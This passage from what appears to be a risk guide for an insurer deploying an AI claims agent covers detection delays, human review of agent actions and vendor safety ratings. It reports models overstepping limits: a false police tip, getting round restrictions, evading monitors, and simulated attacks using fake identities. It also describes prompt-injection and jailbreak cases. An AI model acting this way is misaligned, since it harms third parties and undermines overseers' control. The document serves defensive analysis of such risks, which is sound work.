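### Delay in detection

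Alerts protect the insurer only if someone reads them in time, and even an AI developer can take months to notice what its models have done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases from the company's tests and daily use in which its models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach paywalled data, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites.

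In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police through a web form. It had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

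The model submitted the tip on 18 July. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on 7 October and called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal, but in this case the tip was stopped at the receiving end, not by Anthropic.

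The fourth break-in that Anthropic disclosed from its cybersecurity tests, from January 2026, took even longer to find. Anthropic missed it in a July search because it had overlooked a set of records from runs with internet access. It found those records in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. It carried out the much larger search of 481 million records only after that, and found no further incidents as serious as the four already known. A search for break-ins can easily miss a false statement in a public form, and the police tip was still undiscovered after more than seven weeks when Anthropic published the result on 9 September.

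The number of failures before discovery is roughly the monthly failure rate multiplied by the delay in months. Without the phone call, the insurer could make 2.8 wrong payments a month. If it took 72 days to notice, it would have made nearly seven, worth up to 34,000 euros. If staff noticed within the one-day hold, they could cancel each payment before any money went out.

When detection is too slow, an organisation has to rely on prevention. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The insurer could likewise suspend the agent's payments to new accounts until it knows how quickly its staff respond.

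An organisation can measure how long its clerks take to cancel a payment by sending a harmless test attack through the live system without warning them. Some of these drills should fall outside office hours. The false tip, for example, went out at 11:27 on a Saturday night. If an insurer's clerks start at nine on Monday, an alert raised at that time would wait more than 33 hours, and a payment with a one-day hold would already have gone out.

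## Human review of actions and outputs

Many of the insurer's controls depend on a clerk, who phones a garage about its new account, releases an email that the filter held, or cancels a payment during the one-day delay. These controls work only when the clerk makes the right decision, and recent experiments show that people approve harmful actions more often than most organisations probably assume.

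### Approval, sampling and escalation

Approval means the agent prepares an action and the software waits for a person to agree to it. Sampling means the agent acts at once and a person later checks a random share of its work. Escalation means the agent handles ordinary cases alone, and a rule or filter sends doubtful ones to a person. For example, Claude Code's auto mode resumes asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

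To choose between them, the insurer needs to know whether anyone can undo the harm and whether a reviewer could spot that something is wrong. Its testers can check whether a reviewer could spot the problem by mixing successful attacks with ordinary cases and showing them to a clerk who doesn't know which is which.

| Test finding | Suitable review | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the harm, but a clerk can recognise it beforehand | Approval | A free-form email to a garage |
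| Staff can undo the harm and see it in the records | Sampling | A claim note with the wrong status |
| A rule can separate a few doubtful cases from many harmless ones | Escalation | A payment to a recently changed account |
| A clerk can't see anything wrong | None; restrict access instead | The agent reads an unrelated medical file, then makes a correct payment |

Sampling finds common errors but rarely catches a single attack. If 38 of 3,800 payments are wrong, a random 5% sample has an 86% chance of including at least one of them. If only two are wrong, the chance is about 10%.

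IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight still works. Amazon's cloud business, which interviewed 154 executives for a report, advises starting with human approval and giving an agent more freedom only once it has proved reliable, as with a new employee on probation (summarised in Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*).

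### What a reviewer needs

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that a careful reviewer could easily approve. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

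The reviewer needs independent information. If a clerk compares a forged estimate with the agent's summary of it, the two will match. A call to the number in the insurer's own records can reveal the forgery because the fraudster didn't supply that number.

The reviewer also needs **a display that the agent doesn't control**. An instruction that changes a payment can also make the agent write "account verified by phone" beside it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant believed an agent's log that listed three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two. Anthropic's auto mode hides the agent's own explanations from the classifier that approves its actions, so those explanations can't cause a bad decision. The insurer can do the same for its clerks. The payment software, not the agent, should show the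 account, the amount and the date the account last changed, then make exactly the payment the clerk approved.

Reviewers need the **authority to refuse** as much as they need information. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human reviewer is not a meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or step in after the damage is done. Nor is a clerk who can see the problem but has to close 20 claims an hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends removing such targets and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval.

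Finally, the reviewer needs **time**, which the insurer can budget for only if it knows how many cases it will send them.

### How well people review

Claude Code originally asked its users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes the high acceptance rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop reading them closely.

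A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they do scrutinise some requests. To measure reviewer fatigue, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic built auto mode's classifier to replace most of these approvals. In its first published tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks and 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for oversteps could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

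Few people seem to review approval requests carefully. In a later study, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Adding human approval to the classifier would have stopped few more dangerous commands. The classifier missed 116, and the testers caught six of those. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

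Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this result. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so 13.6% is a poor forecast of how a clerk handling real claims would perform. But the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a forged repair estimate is designed to look normal.

A better display helps. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious, using one of four displays:

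| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

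In the invoice example, the last display shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The improvement over the full log could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the malicious requests, although half of the requests were attacks. A clerk who sees one attack in several hundred payments may well do worse.

Warnings have a smaller effect when the reviewer can't easily check them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks to do with secretly compromised agents. Only 8.6% of those who saw a single notice at the start noticed anything odd, compared with 20% of those who saw constant reminders and 25% of those who got alerts that interrupted their work. The paper reports the group sizes inconsistently, so the difference between the last two figures may mean little. Technical experts did no better than other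 participants. Interrupting alerts raised detection from about 10% to 50% for a web search agent, but only from 9% to 15% for an email agent that leaked data and deleted the evidence. The claims agent's work is closer to the email task than to the search task.

People may also approve harmful actions after asking to review them first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these overreaching actions. When a model screened the actions first, participants approved 46.1%. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and mostly chose "ask me first". They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions the agent asked them about. The groups aren't perfectly comparable,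 because the third group's own rules determined which requests they saw.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to review code from an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. The reviewers fixed 28 of 71 defects, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they were highly confident that the code was correct. On average, they spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, with 12 participants, a new display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. It also made them more confident when they missed an error.

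### How much a clerk can review

Suppose the claims agent makes 4,000 payments a month, and a clerk needs three minutes to compare each with the claim, the policy and the approved amount. Reviewing them all takes 200 hours a month, which is more than a full-time job and costs 8,000 euros at 40 euros an hour. If the insurer provides only 80 hours, clerks have an average of 72 seconds for each payment.

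Suppose that 200 of the 300 monthly payments to new accounts go to people or garages that recently changed their bank details. Reviewing only those 200 takes ten hours and costs 400 euros. The clerk then reviews about ten payments per working day instead of nearly 200.

In the insurer's own test, all seven wrong payments went to a changed account, so this rule would have sent every one to a clerk. But it leaves 3,800 payments unreviewed, which could include:

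- a payment to one of the 100 recipients the insurer has never paid before;
- an inflated payment to a customer's usual account;
- a payment for a windscreen when a clerk had only asked whether the policy covered it;
- a payment to a fraudster who changed the account months ago and waited until it no longer counted as recent.

Suppose there are two such wrong payments a month. Reviewing all 3,800 would take 190 hours and cost 7,600 euros, but a clerk who caught one of the two would save at most 5,000 euros. Adding the 100 first-time recipients to the review takes only five more hours. The payment software can reject inflated amounts automatically. Sampling will show whether the agent often pays claims that a clerk only asked about.

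### The dispute over human approval

Mitchell and colleagues trace this problem back to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Later researchers studied automation bias, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* defines as over-trusting an automated system because it has been reliable in the past. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms used in government. He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

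Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that cyber agencies want human approval to remain in place for high-impact actions. Mitchell and colleagues give a good reason for this: an agent can act in so many ways that nobody can test them all beforehand, so somebody has to judge its actions as it works. A reviewer may also know things the system doesn't, such as that a garage closed last year.

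Critics argue that human review fails at scale. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) expects companies to deploy agents by the thousands. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when agents act faster than people can review, reviewers start approving by reflex, and nobody may notice until something goes wrong. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a filter that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. That result comes from modelling rather than a study of reviewers.

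Attackers could also wear reviewers down deliberately, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers expect such attacks. For example, a fraudster could send the insurer dozens of harmless requests to change bank details before sending the forged one.

The critics are right about large numbers of routine approvals, and the insurer shouldn't ask anyone to approve all 4,000 payments. But reducing the number isn't enough, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The reviewers in these experiments mainly judged what they saw on a screen. A clerk who phones the garage gets an answer from outside the system, which is a better reason to trust the decision than a low caseload. Approval is therefore most useful for a small number of costly or irreversible actions that a clerk can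 check independently. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Testing the reviewers

The insurer chose the phone call on the assumption that clerks would catch nine in ten wrong payments. If they catch only half, the expected monthly cost rises from 3,400 to 9,000 euros, and having staff handle all payments to new accounts would be cheaper, at 5,000 euros. The phone call is cheaper only if clerks catch more than 79% of wrong payments, so the insurer needs to measure the catch rate.

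It can do so with planted attacks, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries:

1. A manager puts a forged change of bank details into a copy of an old repair estimate and sends it through the normal inbox.
2. The payment software blocks the planted payment whatever the clerk decides. Anthropic's study had a similar precaution: it changed only the text that testers saw, so approving a dangerous command did nothing.
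3. Clerks know that such tests happen but not when. Some tests come at the end of a long session, and in some the agent's summary falsely describes the account as verified.
4. The manager also counts how many honest payments the clerks refuse, because a clerk who refused everything would catch every attack.

If clerks catch 13 planted attacks in a row, the insurer can be 95% confident that they catch more than 79% of attacks like these. If they miss one, the insurer needs to plant 21 in total to reach the same conclusion. At one a week, the test takes about three months with no misses and about five with one.

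Regular tests may also keep reviewers alert, but the effect fades quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after an obvious failure by the agent. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they resolved only one of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an annual exercise would do little to keep reviewers alert for the rest of the year. Li and colleagues found that over 90% of people who noticed an attack after reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future, but the study didn't check whether they were.

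Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a canary should get a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge individual performance. The insurer can reduce that risk by reporting results for the whole team and looking first for causes in the work itself. If most misses happen late in a session, for example, shorter sessions would probably help more than another training course.

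## What vendor safety designations say and how reliable they are

The insurer can plant attacks to test its own clerks, but to judge the model it relies largely on the vendor's documents, which often sum up many pages of results in one word, such as "Critical" or "low". A vendor safety designation is a rating, label or tier that a vendor gives its own model or feature to show how dangerous or well protected it is. Danger and protection are separate, because a model that is highly skilled at hacking can also be very hard to misuse. Outside bodies also issue certificates and grades.

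| Designation | What it rates | Who decides | What the insurer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tier, such as "Critical" | The harm a model could do in the world | The vendor | Whether the claims agent will pay a forged estimate |
| Feature label, such as "Elevated Risk" | Whether a feature adds risks that current defences don't fully cover | The vendor | How large the risk is with the insurer's data |
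| Robustness figure in a system card | How often certain attacks succeeded in a certain set-up | The vendor, sometimes with an outside tester | How often attacks succeed in the insurer's own set-up |
| Certificate or grade | Whether a company or product meets a published standard | An outside body | Anything the standard leaves out |

### Capability tiers

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the criteria, which come from the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

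OpenAI made the decision itself, using automated benchmarks and trials supervised by experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. OpenAI found that in one task the model failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded with another that it recalled. The supervised trials are stronger evidence. The experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas of their own. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

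Results from Irregular, an outside security lab, are less clear. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore had to judge whether its own trials covered enough systems to count as "many", and it chose the higher rating. OpenAI describes Astra's "High" rating for biology and chemistry as precautionary. Astra passed the threshold in three of four tests, but two of these may have become too easy to be informative, and laboratory studies could still change the conclusion.

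A capability tier describes what a model could do to the world, and it determines which safeguards the vendor must apply. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. If the insurer built its agent on Astra, it could infer that isolating the agent's machine matters more than before, because Astra might exploit a gap that a weaker model would miss. The rating doesn't show whether the model is safe with the insurer's files and payment tool, because an agent needs no hacking skill to pay a forged repair estimate.

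A lower tier is not reassuring either. In the Gray Swan injection test that OpenAI commissioned, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra, which has the more alarming rating.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, are also easy to misread. A level such as ASL-3 names a set of protections against misuse and theft, whereas "Critical" names a danger. Anthropic applies the protections when a model may have passed a capability threshold. It first used ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make weapons. A higher level therefore means a potentially more dangerous model with stronger protections, and a buyer who reads it as simply "safer" or "riskier" overlooks either the danger or the protections.

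Anthropic also publishes risk reports that rate the chance of a catastrophe in words. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the rating for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, rose from "very low" in the first report to "low" in the second. The company argues in part that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through Anthropic's internal use. So the rating is mostly about events inside Anthropic, and a harm as small as one leaked medical file wouldn't affect it.

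### "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI puts its "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of features in ChatGPT, Codex and its browser Atlas. The industry's protections don't yet fully address the risks of these features. For example, a developer who is about to give Codex internet access sees the label on the settings screen, with an explanation of what changes, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it determines that better safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use, but it doesn't name a test that the feature must pass.

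The insurer can use the labels as a list of features to switch off or justify. The label has only one level, so a feature carries the same warning whether the account holds public brochures or medical files. OpenAI labels only its own features, so the insurer's payment tool will never carry a label, even though it can do far more damage than a search for documentation. The insurer's use also isn't "general use", so if OpenAI removes a label, the insurer shouldn't lift its own restriction for that reason alone.

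### Certificates and grades from outside bodies

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The auditor doesn't attack the model, so a certified vendor may still sell one that obeys planted instructions. The certificate does suggest that somebody at the vendor will deal with a reported flaw in an orderly way. The insurer should read the certificate's scope, because it can cover only part of a company.

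AIUC-1 is closer to the insurer's problem because it is a standard for AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. It combines an audit with technical tests, which the holder must repeat to keep the certificate. Each certificate applies to a particular product, and the insurer assembled its claims agent itself, so a vendor's certificate for another agent wouldn't cover the claims agent's payment tool or inbox.

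AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. It gives a chat model thousands of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and grades the share of unsafe answers on five levels from "Poor" to "Excellent", mostly by comparison with other models. The grade would help an employer choose a chat assistant for its staff, but it is of little use for the claims agent, where the main danger is that somebody else's document triggers a payment or an email.

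### What designations change for customers

At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The standard release refuses tasks such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company admits these limits will block some legitimate defensive work.

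The rating can also affect customers whose work has nothing to do with cybersecurity. OpenAI runs monitors on Astra that may slow, pause or stop a task, and it warns that they will sometimes flag legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a company's own software uses the model through the API, the task simply stops.

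The claims agent would run through that interface. If the monitor stopped a task after the payment went out but before the agent added its note to the claim, a clerk might find no note and pay again. The insurer's software should therefore detect stopped tasks, check what the agent had already done, and pass the claim to a clerk along with that information.

When a request to Claude Fable 5 is flagged, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The work can continue, but the test results for Fable 5 no longer apply to the model doing it, which is another reason to log the model version.

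Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In late June it added a stricter classifier, which also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Most claims emails look nothing like hacking, but an insurer that sells cover against cyberattacks might still have some requests blocked, because a claimant could attach the log of a break-in.

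Customers can respond to such limits only if they know about them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed some hidden restrictions on the model after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A deployer whose agent suddenly performed worse because of a hidden restriction would probably look for the fault in its own instructions or data.

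### Was Fable 5 jailbroken?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed he had bypassed its safety layer by prompting the model with several agents. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak. Its spokesperson told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something such as a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. According to Anthropic, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. It said the classifiers that guard against the worst dangers work separately from the model and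 were still running. It also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

A second dispute, with larger consequences, began when researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for over two weeks. At the time, Anthropic called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It later tested other models on the same tasks. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

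The disagreement is largely about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic conceded that Pliny had got past the model's refusals and that Amazon's technique had reached behaviour the classifiers were meant to block, so both cases look like jailbreaks if getting past any refusal or filter is enough. But Anthropic judges a jailbreak mainly by what an attacker gains from it.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and combines four scores: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however reliably it works. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else did would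 have been severe, but the same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way for a vendor or government to decide what to fix first, but a deployer needs a different standard. If a customer gets a pharmacy's chatbot to name a dose, he learns only what is already on the leaflet, but the chatbot has given medical advice it was never supposed to give. Anthropic also doesn't try to stop users from extracting a model's instructions, and publishes its own, but the GOV.UK Chat team kept its instructions private because they would help attackers.

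Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud or scams, which is the most important detail for the insurer. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the activities these don't cover, but it doesn't specify whether fraud is one of them. So the safeguards in dispute could work perfectly and still let through a repair estimate with a forged bank account.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrower question, since neither case showed that Fable 5 gave an attacker dangerous help unavailable elsewhere. But Anthropic did much of the checking itself, including the search of its usage records that found no dangerous bypass. It reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". A buyer can reasonably conclude that Fable 5 is hard to use for serious hacking, though users may still be able to talk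 it out of a refusal.

### What vendors know and what they publish

Vendors can run tests that their customers can't. They can test the model with its filters off, test a version without safety training, and read the model's internal reasoning. They also have strong attackers. For one of Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker that it hadn't used in training, so the model was less likely to pass because it had already learned the attacks.

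Vendors also publish some results that don't help sales. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's review of Anthropic's August report, lists among that report's disclosures a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. An insurer could hardly have discovered these facts itself. Such admissions deserve more trust than favourable results, because the vendor had a reason to leave them out.

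Vendors' commercial interest shows most clearly in what they put first. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for presenting Astra as much better behaved than Sol while omitting less flattering results from independent testers. In those tests, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the volunteers who maintain free software, and created fake identities. OpenAI did publish the results in the system card, but a buyer who read only the announcement would have missed them. Socket is itself a security vendor and has its own reasons to stress this danger.

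Vendors also publish different kinds of results. VentureBeat compared three vendors in February 2026. Anthropic gave injection success rates for each surface, for up to 200 attempts, with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google gave only Gemini 3's improvements over its own earlier models. Without absolute rates, a buyer can't tell whether "increased resistance" means that the attack success rate fell from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. The vendor that discloses the most can also look the worst, because it has published more failures.

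OpenAI's disclosures have improved since then, but a single document can still contain figures that seem to disagree, and salespeople are likely to quote the more favourable one. The Astra card reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's internal test, and that attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test. The two tests used different attacks and counted success differently.

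Vendors may also use their models to build the tests. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic, under time pressure, had Claude Opus 4.6 debug the software used to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way, but didn't consider the risk significant in that case.

### Tests of a configuration the customer doesn't run

A vendor tests particular configurations, and a customer may run a different one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model behaved more safely with the standing instructions used on claude.ai, the company's chat site, than through the programming interface without them. An insurer that connects its own software to the model doesn't get those instructions automatically.

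The Astra card shows how much such instructions can matter. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, with and without a confirmation policy, a text that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. These are the shares of tests with a bad outcome:

| Outcome | Sol, without → with policy | Astra, without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
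| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |

OpenAI made the tests deliberately difficult, so nobody should expect these rates in daily work. Still, in the tests, the policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. A company that bought Sol because of the 7.4% rate, then replaced the policy with its own instructions, might have had a rate closer to 38%. Astra depends on the policy much less. But the policy didn't reduce Astra's data leaks at all, so it would be a poor substitute for the insurer's limit on which files the agent can open.

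Published figures can also be too pessimistic if the tested configuration differs from the deployed one. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers it uses in its products, and those classifiers would have stopped some of the attacks. The insurer should therefore ask the vendor which instructions, settings and filters were used in testing before relying on any figure.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

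Some vendors let outsiders check their conclusions. In October 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, published a review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

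They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the rating could become outdated as soon as a more capable model appears, even if every safeguard stays in place. They had also seen an internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

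Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, used far more non-public data to examine the danger that AI speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was harsher, finding that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

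METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers catch up. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, but outsiders can't retrace most of the reasoning behind them. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's but not the same as seeing the evidence.

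Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that "auditing" is the right word yet for outside reviews of AI risk. An auditor needs a claim that evidence can confirm or refute, and AI companies don't make standardised claims like this about the risk of losing control of their models. It is also hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test reflects the model's real tendencies or only training that taught it to pass. On this view, a buyer should treat an outside review as a knowledgeable person's opinion that the vendor's judgement is reasonable, not as a repeated measurement.

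In the August risk report, Anthropic also retroactively worsened its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, after discovering a gap in its classifiers for those weapons that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Until that discovery, neither Anthropic nor the buyers who relied on the better rating had any way of knowing it was wrong.

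## How much to test yourself

The vendor and the deployer can each run some tests that the other can't. No insurer could reasonably have found the gap in Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic, in turn, couldn't have found the weakness that let the claims agent pay into a forged account, because the payment tool belongs to the insurer.

### What each side can test

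Tests of a model's inner workings need access that customers of a closed model don't have. Tests of dangerous capabilities are also a job for the vendor and the specialists it hires. A customer who tried to repeat OpenAI's browser attack with GPT-6 Astra would trigger the vendor's filters, and the vendor might treat the account as risky.

Large campaigns like Gray Swan's competition are too expensive for most customers. It would also be wasteful for every insurer to run one, because the results are useful to all customers of the same model.

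The deployer has to test its own tools, data, permissions and instructions. The vendor doesn't know that the claims agent's account can open every customer's file, or what a badly scanned estimate from a village garage looks like. It also hasn't tested the insurer's instructions, which can greatly affect the results, as OpenAI's confirmation policy did with Sol.

Sometimes a third company sits between the two. If the insurer had bought a finished claims agent from a software firm, that firm could test the payment tool and the default settings once for all its customers. The insurer would still have to test the accounts it connects and the permissions it grants.

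### A hospital model that failed a local test

A vendor's figure can be accurate for the vendor's own data but wrong for a customer's. For example, hundreds of hospitals used a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the US health-records software company that offered the model, reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

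In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it would have raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

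Much of the difference comes from timing. Wong and colleagues used the scores from before sepsis set in. When they added scores from up to three hours afterwards, the result rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. But a warning is much less useful once the patient is ill and the doctors may have noticed.

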